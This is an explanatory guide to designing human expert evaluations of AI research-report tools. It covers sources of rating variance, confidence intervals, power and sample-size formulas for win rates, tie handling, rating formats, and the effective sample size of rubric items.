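# How many expert raters and tasks a human evaluation of AI-written reports needs

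## What these evaluations measure and where their errors come from

In a human evaluation of AI-written reports, people, usually experts in the subject, read reports by two or more AI products and judge which product writes better ones. These products, which vendors often call "deep research" tools or agents, take a question, search for sources and return several pages of text with citations. Such reports can't be checked against an answer key, so developers and buyers rely on expert judgement. Experts are slow and expensive, so many studies use only two or three per report and a few dozen reports. Whether the result can be trusted depends on how much the scores would have changed with different experts or questions.

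The table below is an invented example. An evaluator compares two *systems*, A and B, which are AI products or models that write reports. The evaluator writes four *tasks*, questions such as how far heat pumps would cut a cold city's winter gas demand, and gives each task to both systems, which produces eight *reports*. Three energy experts, the *raters*, each score all eight reports from 1 to 10 without knowing which system wrote which. One rater's judgement of one report is a *rating*, so the table holds 24 ratings. This is a *crossed design* because every rater judges every system's report on every task.

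| | Rater 1: A | Rater 1: B | Rater 2: A | Rater 2: B | Rater 3: A | Rater 3: B | A's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Task 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Task 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 | −1.0 |
| Task 4 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

System A averages 6.33 and system B 5.83, so A leads by half a point. The 24 scores differ for several reasons, only one of which is that A may be better.

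### Why the scores differ

Some tasks are harder than others. Reports on Task 2 average 4.5, and reports on Task 1 average 7.2. This doesn't distort the comparison, because both systems wrote reports on the same four tasks.

Raters differ in *rater leniency*, the habit of scoring everything high or low. Rater 2 gives 7.5 on average and Rater 3 gives 5.0, a difference five times as large as A's lead. This difference also cancels out here, because each rater scored both systems and we can subtract each rater's score for B from their score for A. It would not cancel out if Rater 2 had read only A's reports and Rater 3 only B's. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) re-analysed 15 raters' scores of news summaries produced by 19 methods. Many summaries had only one rater. The model T5 came first on raw averages, but two other models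 overtook it after a statistical adjustment for how harsh each rater was and how much of the scale each one used. They present the analysis as a proof of concept, so the new ranking is uncertain, but the old one clearly depended partly on which raters had read which summaries.

Subtraction does not remove *system-by-task variation*, the tendency of some tasks to suit one system. A leads by a point on Tasks 1, 2 and 4 and trails by a point on Task 3. Perhaps Task 3 depends on figures buried in tables, which B reads better. If two of the four tasks had been of that kind, A's average lead would have been zero. Adding tasks reduces this error because a larger set is less likely to contain a disproportionate share of tasks that suit one system.

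*System-by-rater variation* is harder to deal with. Rater 1 prefers A by 1.5 points and Rater 2 prefers it by 1.0, while Rater 3 prefers B by 1.0. If Rater 3 cares most about sourcing and the other two care most about breadth, they will keep disagreeing however many tasks are added. A hundred more tasks would measure these three raters' preferences very precisely but wouldn't show which system a fourth expert would prefer. If the panel had instead had one rater like Rater 1 and two like Rater 3, B would have won.

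The remaining variation is noise. Rater 2 usually puts A ahead by 1.0, and A's lead on Task 1 is half a point larger than on the average task, so the expected lead for Rater 2 on Task 1 is 1.5. The actual lead is 1. Fatigue, a misread paragraph, the order of reading and rounding to whole numbers can all produce differences of this size. The systems also add some noise, because most of them write a different report each time they run. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates variation between questions from a model's inconsistency on the same question. An evaluator who collects only one report per system and task cannot make that separation, and so cannot tell whether B did well on Task 3 because the task suits B or because B had a lucky run.

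Each of these sources contributes a *variance component*, its share of the total variation. Most of these components can be estimated from a completely crossed study, in which every rater scores every output. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers rated how well eight language models summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis, on a scale from 1 to 5. This task is very different from rating research reports, but all three people rated every output, giving 6,960 ratings in total. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences in rater leniency made up 22.1% of the total variation, and differences between sentences made up 18.8%. Differences between the eight systems, which the study was designed to measure, made up only 0.7%. Disagreement between raters about the systems accounted for more variation than that. Leaving out one rater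 changed the top-ranked system in two of the three possible cases, and Claude-3-Haiku came first or last depending on which two raters remained.

### From a lead to a margin of error

A *mean* is an ordinary average. *Variance* measures how widely numbers scatter around their mean. It is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than the count. A's leads on the four tasks are 1, 1, −1 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The squared distances are 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which add up to 3, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 1. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, also 1 here, and describes a typical distance from the mean.

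The *standard error* describes the scatter of the mean itself: how much A's average lead would typically change if the evaluator repeated the study with a fresh draw of tasks. For $n$ independent numbers with standard deviation $s$ it is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which for the four tasks is $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

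Working with leads instead of separate scores has already saved a good deal. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons as a free gain in precision, and the reason is visible in the formula for the variance of a difference:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term, the covariance, is large when both systems do well on the same tasks and badly on the same tasks. In the invented table, an evaluator who treated A's four task averages as unrelated to B's would get a standard error of 0.88 instead of 0.5.

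A *confidence interval* uses the standard error to give a range around the estimate. For large samples, the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side. With only four tasks, the correct multiplier is 3.18, because four tasks give a poor estimate of how much results vary between tasks. The interval for A's lead then runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so B could well be the better system. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting a confidence interval for the difference between two systems rather than one for each system.

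*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that the "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method over many studies: if all the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. It is not the chance that a repeat study's estimate will fall inside the first study's interval. Even under ideal conditions, with two equally precise studies, that chance is only 83%.

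In practice, most mistakes come from the assumption about what to count. The interval from −1.1 to 2.1 treats the four tasks as a sample and keeps the three raters fixed, so it covers a repeat with new tasks and the same raters. A repeat with the same tasks and new raters requires an interval based on the three raters' leads of 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0. Their standard error is 0.76, and the interval runs from −2.8 to 3.8. Treating all twelve task-and-rater leads as independent would give a much narrower interval, −0.5 to 1.5, but it would be wrong because the twelve leads share four tasks and three raters. Most evaluators want a conclusion that holds for new tasks and new raters together. This report gives the formula for that case where it calculates the number of tasks and raters.

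The same choice determined what Sadab and Sakhawat found. When they compared the systems sentence by sentence on the raters' averaged scores, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed *significantly*, meaning that a difference so large would be unusual if the two systems were equally good. When they counted each rater as one observation, no pair did. With only three raters, the second analysis could detect only very large and very consistent differences, so it leaves open whether the eight systems are equally good.

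*Statistical power* is the chance, fixed before any ratings are collected, that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose A's true lead is half a point and its leads on individual tasks vary as much as they do in the table. A new study with four tasks and the same three experts would then have a power of about 11%, so it would miss this difference roughly eight times in nine. Researchers usually aim for 80%, but Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two teams each run a study with that power on a real effect, both will find it at most 64% of the time. In 32% of cases only one team will find it, and readers will probably think the two results contradict each other.

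### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns *reliability*, which is whether repeating the study would give the same result. *Validity* is whether the ratings measure the quality the evaluator cares about. A study can have one without the other, so each needs its own check. *SPHERE* (2025), a template for documenting evaluations of AI systems that people work with, calls for designers to check both.

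The emoji ratings had a validity problem as well as an unreliable ranking. The highest-scoring models were, with few exceptions, the ones that produced the most emojis, and average output length accounted for 78.7% of the variation between systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat looked only at cases where two models had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, Gemini-2.0-Flash moved from sixth place to first. Only one of the three raters strongly preferred longer outputs, and averaging their scores had hidden this difference.

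Something similar could easily happen with reports, where length, polish and numerous citations are easier to notice than a false claim deep in the text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) follows the standard practice of dividing measurement errors into random and systematic ones. Adding raters averages out random error but not systematic error. If most experts in a field give credit for length, for example, a larger study will only estimate the wrong score more precisely. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) raises the related problem of coverage, asking whether an evaluation covers the full scope of what it claims to measure "or only an easily measurable subset". Experts who score clarity and structure without opening any sources may agree with one another, but a buyer who needs accurate reports will learn little from their scores.

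Pushing raters to agree can even reduce validity. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three certified examiners grade the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners' scores were close where the official grading rules settled the matter, but the rules did not cover answers that reached the right conclusion and left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Both readings are coherent, and the researchers chose not to train the examiners towards a common standard because that would have erased the difference they wanted to observe. If one system in a comparison habitually omitted key sources, a split like this would appear as system-by-rater variation, and the evaluator would have to decide whether the strict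 rater was an outlier or the only one applying the standard that matters.

### What evaluators currently do

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current practice. The study used keywords and language models to search 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 for those in which people judged generated text. It then drew a sample from 2024 and 2025, and five readers coded 284 papers by hand.

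Among papers that gave the figures, the median was 3 annotators (the field's usual word for raters) and 170 samples, and the number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. Only 9% of the papers reported a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the human ratings. At most 9% therefore gave a margin of error, since a standard deviation alone was enough to be counted. None used a power analysis, which calculates the sample size needed to detect a given difference. Of the papers with more than one annotator, 51% reported *agreement*, a measure of how closely the raters' judgements matched. Of all the papers, 23% did not state how many annotators took part.

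The coders gave credit for any information on a point, however thin, so the gaps are, if anything, larger than reported. Missing information doesn't prove bad practice, since some teams may have trained their raters carefully without mentioning it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. This second audit used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, and found that researchers document human judgements less fully when collecting them to evaluate models than when collecting them to build datasets.

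Mei and colleagues cover many kinds of medium and long generated text, including dialogue, summaries, answers to questions and stories as well as multi-page reports. Their median of 170 samples is therefore a poor guide to how many reports a study can have rated. In the expert check in *DRBench Pro* (2026), six systems each wrote one report for each of 12 tasks, and three raters scored each of the 72 reports. *DEER* (2025) collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports, and *Deep-Reporter* (2026) had three experts score 30 reports. All three studies used the experts mainly to check an automatic scoring method rather than to establish that one system beats another.

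"Three raters" can also mean three *ratings per report* or a *rater pool* of three, where the pool is everyone who took part. *DRBench Pro* had three ratings per report and a pool of ten. The same three people read all six reports on a given task, so their leniency cancelled out within that task, while the study as a whole drew on ten people's preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a pool of 16 experts, with three judging each of its 5,651 pairs of reports. If the same three people had read everything in either study, the number of ratings would have been the same, but the results would have depended on three people's tastes.

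## Stating the conclusion and the smallest difference that matters

Before deciding how many experts and tasks to pay for, an evaluator should write down the exact conclusion they hope to publish or act on. "A writes better reports than B" is too vague because it doesn't specify which questions or whose judgement. There are four common ways to complete it, and enough ratings for one can be far too few for another.

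### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Tasks | Raters | Errors that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B on these tasks, in these experts' eyes | Fixed | Fixed | Noise |
| A beats B on new tasks, in these experts' eyes | Sample | Fixed | Noise, system-by-task variation |
| A beats B on new tasks, for new experts too | Sample | Sample | Noise, system-by-task and system-by-rater variation |
| A reaches an absolute standard on new tasks, for new experts | Sample | Sample | All of the above, plus task difficulty and rater leniency |

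Tasks or raters are *fixed* when the conclusion covers only those in the study, and a *sample* when they represent a larger population.

A claim about only the tasks and experts in the study does little more than describe the data. In the invented example, A led B by half a point on four energy tasks. Only noise bears on whether that is true, since the claim doesn't extend to other tasks or experts. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) note in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when a claim concerns two models on one test set, the observed difference is the true difference, but that researchers rarely want to make so narrow a claim.

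A claim about new tasks suits a company whose own three analysts will keep reading all the reports. In the example, the interval for that claim ran from −1.1 to 2.1. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy across all similar questions. According to NIST's summary, the intervals for accuracy across all similar questions are larger, and two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly across all similar ones.

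Anyone who publishes a comparison for others to use usually needs the claim about new experts as well. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) similarly defines a system's true quality as its average score over unlimited judgements of outputs from a whole population of inputs. When the claim covers new experts, lasting differences between experts count as error.

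An absolute standard might require A's reports to average at least 6. Without a second system's scores to subtract, differences in rater severity and task difficulty that cancelled in the comparison now affect the result. The three raters in the example gave A averages of 6.5, 8.0 and 4.5, so A passes with two of them and fails with the third. Task difficulty matters too, since A averaged 7.7 on Task 1 and 5.0 on Task 2.

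Treating tasks or raters as a sample assumes they were chosen nearly at random, which is seldom the case. Thirty questions from one energy analyst represent the questions that analyst would ask, and three colleagues from one consultancy mostly represent that consultancy. It helps to name the population in the claim, for example "questions that city energy departments ask, judged by practising engineers", and then to gather tasks and raters as widely as that wording implies.

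### From a difference to a number of tasks

The easiest case to calculate is a *win rate*, the share of tasks on which experts prefer A's report. Suppose each task gets one verdict, there are no ties, and a different expert supplies each verdict, so that the verdicts are independent. Count a win for A as 1 and a loss as 0. If A's true win rate is $p$, these ones and zeros have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% and barely changes nearby. The 95% margin for $n$ tasks is then

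$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about plus or minus 18 percentage points with 30 tasks, 10 with 100 and 5 with 385. If system A wins 18 of 30 tasks, its true win rate could plausibly be from 42% to 78%.

Planning for power takes more tasks than the margin suggests. Say A's true win rate is 60%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting that A is better. If the systems were equally good, observed win rates would scatter around 0.5 with a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The evaluator will therefore declare A better only when its observed rate exceeds

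$$0.5 + 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.980}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a true rate of 60%, observed rates scatter around 0.6, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}/\sqrt{n} = 0.490/\sqrt{n}$. In a normal distribution, 80% of results lie above the point 0.842 standard errors below the mean, which here is

$$0.6 - 0.842 \times \frac{0.490}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.6 - \frac{0.412}{\sqrt{n}}$$

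The study has 80% power when the two points are equal, which means $0.1 = 1.392/\sqrt{n}$, so $\sqrt{n} = 13.92$ and $n = 193.8$, or 194 tasks. With 100 tasks, a true win rate of 60% would be almost exactly at the threshold, and the study would fail to detect it about half the time.

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page on testing the share of defective products, gives the general formula. For a rate to beat $p_0$ and a true rate $p_1$,

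$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% test and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power or 1.282 for 90%. Against 50%, it gives these counts:

| True win rate | Tasks for 80% power | Tasks for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |

Halving the distance from 50% multiplies the count by about four. The handbook also recommends adding $1/(p_1 - p_0)$, a correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole numbers of wins, which raises the 80% column to 52, 204 and 803. Lakens argues in *Sample Size Justification* that the customary 80% has no solid justification. An evaluation with 80% power misses one real difference in five, so an evaluator who can't repeat the study may prefer the 90% column. Both columns assume a single comparison between two systems,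 and several comparisons need more tasks.

The formula also works for absolute standards. Suppose a buyer requires more than 80% of reports to be usable, and the true share is 90%. The buyer only needs to know whether the share exceeds the standard, so 1.645 replaces 1.96, and the evaluation would need 83 tasks. If the true share is 85%, it would need 368.

### Ties and shared raters

When experts judge some comparisons to be ties, the win rate depends on how those ties are counted. Suppose system A wins 48% of tasks, loses 32% and ties 20%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) drops ties, which would give A a win rate of 60%. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model, counts a tie as half a win, which would give 58%. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which compares AI research agents by their benchmark scores, counts a tie as a win for neither side, which would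 give 48%. Under this last rule, a win rate of 50% no longer means that two systems are equal, because equally good systems that tie on 20% of tasks would each win 40%.

Ties also raise the number of tasks needed. An evaluator who drops them needs 194 decisive verdicts to detect a 60% win rate, which takes 243 tasks if a fifth end in a tie. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the win rate to 58% but still requires 243 tasks, provided the calculation uses the smaller standard deviation that ties produce. Putting 58% into the formula above without that adjustment gives 305, which is too many. Lee finds that ties are concentrated among closely matched systems, which already require the most tasks. Dropping ties also limits the claim to tasks on which experts saw a difference, so a buyer should see the share of ties as well.

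If a few raters supply all the verdicts and the claim extends to other experts, every count above is a minimum, because adding tasks doesn't average out those raters' lasting preferences. Card and colleagues simulated rating studies using the variation between raters and items found in several large datasets. In their high-variation setting, which was typical of most of those datasets, three raters and 100 items gave too little power to detect a true difference smaller than a fifth of the scale, or 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The texts were far shorter than research reports, so this figure may not carry over. Lee found almost no loss of precision from correlated verdicts in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, but tested only for correlation between verdicts on the same prompt. With a small panel, correlation between verdicts from the same rater is the greater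 concern.

### Choosing the difference

A study needs almost 17 times as many comparisons to detect a 55% win rate as to detect a 70% win rate, so the evaluator needs a reason for the figure they choose. The *smallest difference that matters* is the smallest true difference that would change what somebody does.

Costs can sometimes determine the smallest difference that matters. Suppose A costs 20 dollars more per report than B, and the better of two reports saves an editor an hour, worth 100 dollars. With a win rate of $p$, A saves an hour on a share $p$ of tasks and loses one on the rest, a net gain of $2p - 1$ hours per report. A breaks even when $2p - 1 = 0.2$, a win rate of 60%. If A cost 10 dollars more, the break-even rate would be 55%, and at 40 dollars more it would be 70%.

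A study designed to detect a 60% win rate can find that A is significantly better than B without showing that A's rate is that high. If A won 112 of 194 tasks (58%), the confidence interval would run from 51% to 65%. A buyer who considers A worth the money only if it wins more than 60% of tasks would have to test against 60% instead of 50%. If A's true win rate is 70%, this takes 182 tasks rather than 47.

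Where costs are unclear, evaluators can borrow a method from clinical trials. In *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference*, Cook, Julious and colleagues (2018) say that the difference should be important to at least one group with a stake in the result. They favour asking such people directly what difference is important, or "anchoring" a score to a judgement those people find easier to make. An evaluator could ask experts which pairs of reports differ enough to change their choice of system, and then check how far apart the scores of those pairs are. Cook and colleagues treat the conventional labels of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations for small, medium and large differences as a last resort.

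They also observe that many trial teams seem to choose the difference to suit their budget. It is more honest to start with the number of tasks the budget allows and calculate what difference they can detect. Thirty tasks give 80% power only if the true win rate is at least about 75%, and the evaluator can ask whether anyone expects so large a gap. Among 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive verdicts each, Lee found a median win rate of 82% for the better one. However, clearly different pairs tend to attract more verdicts, and six of the 34 still had win rates within 10 points of 50%. Leading systems can be much closer. Wei and Jia report that the top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 translation contest were within 3 points of one another on a 100-point scale. Detecting a 1-point difference would take at least 10,000 judgements, even from annotators who made no random errors,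 and Wei and Jia question whether so small a difference is always worth knowing.

### Why a small pilot can't supply it

Suppose A wins 14 of 20 pilot tasks. An evaluator who plans for a true win rate of 70% would need 47 more tasks. But the pilot's margin of error is 20 points, and a system with a true win rate of 55% would win at least 14 tasks in 13% of such pilots. If the true rate is 55%, the evaluator needs 783 tasks, and a study with 47 has roughly a 10% chance of detecting the difference. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a pilot with 200 patients finds a 4-point gain in survival, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true gain is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many patients as it would for a 4-point gain.

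Selection makes this worse, because teams tend to go ahead when a pilot implies an affordable main study, and pilots that exaggerate the difference are the most likely to imply one. *When power analyses based on pilot data are biased* calls this follow-up bias and shows in simulations that it leaves main studies with too little power. Small published studies can also exaggerate differences. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer one system, and a study asks 25 people. The study has about 30% power, and significance requires at least 18 of the 25 to agree, so any significant result will put the preference at 72% or more. A larger pilot doesn't help much, because one large enough to estimate the difference well would make the main study redundant (*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology*, 2026).

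Lee nevertheless recommends collecting 30 to 100 decisive verdicts and planning from the observed win rate. In Lee's worked example, a rate of 56% from 50 verdicts leads to a main study of 731 verdicts at 90% power. But the 95% interval around that rate runs from 42% to 70%. At 70%, the same formula gives 66 verdicts, and below 50%, B is the better system. The margins after 50 verdicts did correlate at 0.93 with the final ones, but some of the chatbots differed enormously, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The correlation is therefore little evidence that a pilot can tell 55% from 60%. A pilot does work as a coarse screen, which is also how Lee describes it. If A wins 45 of 50, the main study doesn't need 783 tasks. Cook and colleagues instead recommend using pilots to estimate the standard deviation and the amount of missing data.

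Gelman and colleagues estimate a realistic difference by starting with the effect when everything works as intended, then reducing it to account for cases where the effect is smaller or absent. Suppose A reads tables better and should win 80% of tasks that depend heavily on them, a lead of 30 points over an even split. If its lead on tasks involving tables ranges from 0 to 30 points, the average is about 15. If half of all tasks involve no tables, the overall lead falls to 7.5 points, a win rate of 57.5%. Detecting a win rate of 80% would take 20 tasks, while detecting 57.5% would take 347. Gelman and colleagues assume by default that half the cases show no effect, but that default is for medicine and social science, so evaluators should replace it with a count from their own tasks. If the buyer's break-even rate is 60%, a realistic guess of 57.5% is a reason to buy the cheaper system, or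 at least to doubt that a large study would change the decision.

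## Choosing what experts judge and counting the hours

A study that needs 194 verdicts might take 40 hours of expert time or more than 300, depending on what each verdict involves. Most evaluators use one of four formats, shown here with made-up examples for the heat pump question.

| Format | What the expert does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | Reads two or more reports on the same task and picks the best or ranks them | A's report is better than B's |
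| Named qualities | Scores or compares the reports on one quality at a time | Sourcing: A 7, B 5 |
| Rubric items | Answers a list of specific questions written for the task | Does the report give the city's peak winter gas demand? Yes |
| Single claims | Checks whether one statement is true, or whether its source supports it | "Heat pumps would cut demand by 40%": unsupported |

### Overall preference

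An overall preference takes the least preparation. The expert gets the question and the reports, without the systems' names, and says which report is best. The time this takes depends mainly on how closely the expert reads. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* suggest 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flagged any pair that an annotator finished in under three minutes. At 240 words a minute, reading two 3,000-word reports takes 25 minutes, so experts on that schedule would have to skim them.

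*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) gave experts more time to read. It hired five, four in computer science and one in mathematics, through a freelance platform at an average of $31 an hour. An expert read three reports on a computer science question one at a time, then ranked them gold, silver and bronze, with ties allowed. Each set of three took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets, drawn from six systems, which comes to at least 300 hours and roughly $10,000.

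Ranking three reports, A, B and C, gives three pairwise verdicts at about 16 minutes each, but only one of them compares A with B. The verdicts also aren't independent, because an expert who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. An evaluator who needs 194 verdicts on A against B still needs 194 rankings that include both.

The study checked ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark in which a language model scores reports on relevance, coverage and citations. Hwang and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well those scores matched the experts' rankings. Tau was 0.40 for the ordering of systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preference works well for comparing systems but poorly for assessing single reports or single qualities.

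The first half of that conclusion has little support in their own data, which cover only six systems and so only 15 pairs. The experts' final ranking and the benchmark's disagree on four of those pairs, and two unrelated rankings would match at least that well about 14% of the time. A better, more general argument for that half is that averaging over many tasks cancels much of the noise in single verdicts.

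Much of the mismatch came from one system, Elicit, which the benchmark ranked second and the experts fifth. The researchers had converted all the reports to a common format to hide their source, and they suspect that this made Elicit's reports look worse than they would to its users. In *GDPval* (2025), by contrast, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues tested AI models on professional work without altering style or content, and they warn that graders may have recognised some models. Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. If the buyer's staff will see the original formatting, it is probably better to keep it and remove only the names.

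### Scores on named qualities

An overall preference doesn't show why a system won. Hwang and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the experts judged individual qualities before ranking the reports. For each report, an expert flagged irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale, and picked five to eight central claims to check against their citations. The expert also rated four aspects of the writing, such as organisation and flow. Experts spent 90 minutes on a set of three reports, about twice as long as in the first version.

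The extra time was worthwhile for measuring coverage. The benchmark's coverage score and the experts' overall preference agreed on only 25% of pairs. With the experts' own coverage ratings instead, agreement rose to about 59%. Asking separately made almost no difference for citation precision, the share of citations that support their claims. An evaluator who plans to say "A covers the topic better" should therefore ask experts about coverage directly, but doesn't need to collect separate scores on qualities that won't affect the decision.

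Separate scores can also help explain why raters disagree. One expert's overall preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's followed relevance and how fully the citations supported the claims. In the invented example, only Rater 3 preferred B. Scores for sourcing and breadth would show whether Rater 3 saw different strengths in the reports than the other raters did, or saw the same strengths but weighed them differently.

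However, experts don't fully separate the qualities they judge. *SurveyLens* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written literature surveys, compared experts' verdicts on outline, content and references. The results suggested that section titles and headings had partly influenced the verdicts on content. The paper suggests showing raters the content without titles and headings, which takes more preparation.

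Asking more questions about the same reports does not increase the number of reports or raters. In *CompareDR* (2026), one reviewer compared 80 pairs of reports overall and on five qualities. The resulting 480 answers cover only 80 pairs and reflect one person's preferences.

### Rubric items

A *rubric* or checklist breaks a good answer into specific points. For example, *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gives a nine-item checklist for a question about the US market for enterprise AI services. One item is whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. A checklist shows readers where a report lost points, which a preference doesn't. But it gives no credit for a good idea that the checklist's writer didn't foresee.

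The best direct comparison of rubrics with preferences comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used different prompts to have Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences between pairs of answers. The answer meant to be better won 66.9% of comparisons by preference and 54.2% by rubric score. Preferences also took the lawyers less than half as much time as rubric scores.

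That difference greatly changes the sample size a study needs. By the formula for win rates, detecting a rate of 66.9% with 80% power takes 67 independent verdicts, while detecting 54.2% takes 1,111. The figure of 1,111 is somewhat unfair to rubrics because it ignores how far apart the scores were. But preferences also ordered the three levels within a task far more accurately, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for rubrics.

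Here, "better" means whatever the prompts changed, which the rubrics may not have covered. If two systems differed mainly in how many required points they included, a rubric could do much better than it did in this study. Yang and colleagues limit their result to the way they constructed quality and the rubrics they used.

### Why many items don't replace many reports

Grading with rubrics can take many labels even when there are few reports. To check its automatic judges, *DRBench Pro* had people decide whether 12 reports satisfied a total of 3,695 rubric items, about 308 per report. Two annotators labelled each item and a third settled disagreements, so the work took at least 7,390 labels.

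Items on the same report tend to pass or fail together. If a system didn't find the city's energy statistics, its report will fail every item that depends on them. These items therefore provide less information than the same number spread over separate reports. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

Suppose there are $k$ reports with $m$ items each. Score an item 1 if the report satisfies it and 0 if not, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these scores. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two items on the same report, and assume that items on different reports are independent. The variance of one report's total score is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, each covariance being $\rho\sigma^2$:

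$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the report's average score, and averaging over $k$ reports divides it by $k$:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of $n$ independent items would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 3,695 items, 12 reports and an illustrative correlation of 0.05, the denominator is $1 + 306.9 \times 0.05 = 16.3$, so the items provide as much information as about 226 independent ones. If reports satisfy about half of the items, the 95% margin of error on that share is 6.5 percentage points. Treating all 3,695 items as independent would give a margin of 1.6 points.

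As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds $k/\rho$. The table shows how much the effective sample size depends on the correlation, which the evaluator has to estimate from data.

| Illustrative correlation within a report | What 3,695 items from 12 reports are worth | Limit for 12 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908 | 1,200 |
| 0.05 | 226 | 240 |
| 0.20 | 59 | 60 |

At a correlation of 0.05, 20 items per report would give an effective sample of 123, and fifteen times as many items per report would less than double it. Spreading about that larger total over 370 reports, with ten items on each, would give an effective sample of about 2,550.

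The formula also works for comparing two systems, A and B, on the same rubric, with tasks taking the place of reports. The evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item and uses the correlation between those differences within a task. *DRBench Pro* avoided the worst version of this mistake by calculating agreement within each of its 12 reports and then averaging. Anyone quoting the result should consider the number of reports as well as the figure of 3,695.

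### Checking single claims

A report can satisfy a rubric item with a false statement if raters judge only whether the required content is present, as the annotators in *DRBench Pro* did. Accuracy therefore needs a separate check.

The easier check is whether a cited source supports the claim. Hwang and colleagues had 15 researchers check 80 claims this way, using supplied excerpts from the sources. A claim counted as fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it.

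Checking whether a claim is true is harder, since a cited source may be outdated or disputed. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in an area where they had published, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. The students knew that some claims would be hidden tests, but not which ones. The researchers had altered 120 of the 143 test claims to make them false, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

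Working alone, the experts were right on 60.8% of the test claims. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because only 23 were true. The experts made about 56 mistakes, so they must have accepted at least 33 false claims. The test was deliberately hard, so their 39% error rate may not apply to ordinary reports. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set turned out to be unsupported.

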